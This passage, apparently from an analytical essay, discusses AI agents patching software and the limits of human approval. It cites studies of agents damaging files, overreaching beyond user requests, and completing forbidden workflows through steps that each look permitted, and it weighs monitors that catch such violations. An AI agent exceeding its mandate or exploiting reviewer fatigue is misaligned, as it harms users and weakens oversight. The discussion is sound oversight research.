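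Such a rule should at first cover only patches that the software's maintainers have released, not patches that an agent writes and installs itself. Reviewers in the AI Cyber Challenge study rejected many agent-written patches that had passed every automatic test. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is still worse at fixing bugs than at exploiting them.

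Staged rollout and rollback limit the damage when the rule turns out to be wrong. With 1,000 web servers, the agent could patch ten, watch them for 15 minutes, continue with 100, and then do the rest. If the first ten fail, customers may not notice. But going slowly does not expose every defect. Microsoft had begun to deploy its faulty fix in the summer, months before the outage. Rollback can also fail, for example when the new version has converted a database into a form that the old version cannot read. Even a successful rollback brings back the original flaw, and by then attackers have had time to study the patch.

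If nobody responds, a patch subject to a veto goes ahead, while one that needs approval does not. A veto is probably the better default for a flaw under attack on a public server, since the person on duty may be asleep. A patch for a machine that keeps a patient alive should wait for approval.

### Whether operators should set the pace

The calculation above favours operators, because they know better than anyone what an outage would cost and when they could best tolerate one. A payroll company can restart its servers on most nights but not on the last day of the month, and a software vendor would not know that. Operators also have to deal with angry customers if a patch fails. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* describes older British guidance that similarly leaves a decision not to update to the business as a whole rather than to its security team.

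The record of 43 days counts against them. The delay is partly because an operator bears all the harm of an outage immediately, while its customers bear much of the harm of a data theft. An operator who considers only its own losses will therefore set *A* too low and wait too long. Attackers can also use a compromised server against other people, who had no say in when its owner patched it.

Updating by default deals with some of this while leaving the decision to the operator. The vendor's patch is installed unless the operator refuses it, so somebody has to decide to delay it and, ideally, sign for that decision. CISA's directive goes further and sets when the most dangerous flaws must be patched. That is easier to justify for federal agencies, which hold other people's data and already answer to the government, than for a private company whose equipment CISA has never seen.

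### When approval becomes a formality

Both FedTrust-CVDv2 and the stricter levels of the matrix depend on a person to consider the request. In Syed and Khan's formula, *H* is true once that person approves, however little time they spent on the evidence. Syed and Khan acknowledge that reviewers can become overloaded, and experience with agents in ordinary office and programming work suggests that this happens easily.

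*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request contained too little information. A request to run a script, for instance, can look routine without showing what the script will do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave similar reasons for repeatedly approving requests, including habit, fatigue and pressure to finish. A hundred past approvals may therefore be weak evidence that an operator should give an agent more autonomy.

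One reply is that people make better decisions when they are given better requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which seems fine, but several steps earlier it filled the file with raw invoices.

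Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

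People clearly made fewer mistakes when they had more information. The benefit of linking the facts is less certain. After adjustment, it was an improvement of 7.9 percentage points over the plain log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, there were seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each of the two screens. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although each person made only twelve decisions. A tired security engineer with a long queue might do worse, though training would help.

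Another reply is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that always blocks the most dangerous actions, always allows harmless ones, and sends only the rest to a person. The system sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they could be undone. This saves people's attention for the difficult cases, but if the system classes a dangerous action as harmless, no person will see it.

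That approach also requires people to commit themselves beforehand, and they may not want to. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The day included 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action separately. Others first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

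The standing rules stopped less of the overreach, by about 20 percentage points. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions as actions came up, which they had hoped to avoid. People approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under this system. Requests fell from 18 to about 11 per participant, but people were no stricter when they had fewer to consider.

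This is a real problem for approval in advance, although the participants were supervising everyday errands, not servers. If a security team writes "ask" beside every kind of patch, it has approved nothing in advance. Someone must still decide on each patch as it comes up, possibly at night, with less information and more pressure than the team had when it wrote the rule.

Software can do part of the checking. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracked where an agent's files came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, one agent completed 5.0% of unsafe actions, down from 43.3%. FedTrust-CVDv2's gate would catch a changed recipient list even if a tired reviewer missed it. Neither tool can judge whether to tell a hospital about a flaw this week or next, so some decisions still need a person who has time to make them.

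An organisation could test whether its reviewers have that time by slipping a few requests that deserve refusal into the queue and counting how many get through, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. It could also limit how many requests one person may approve in a day. If there were too few reviewers, the queue would grow, and managers would see the shortage before a bad approval revealed it.
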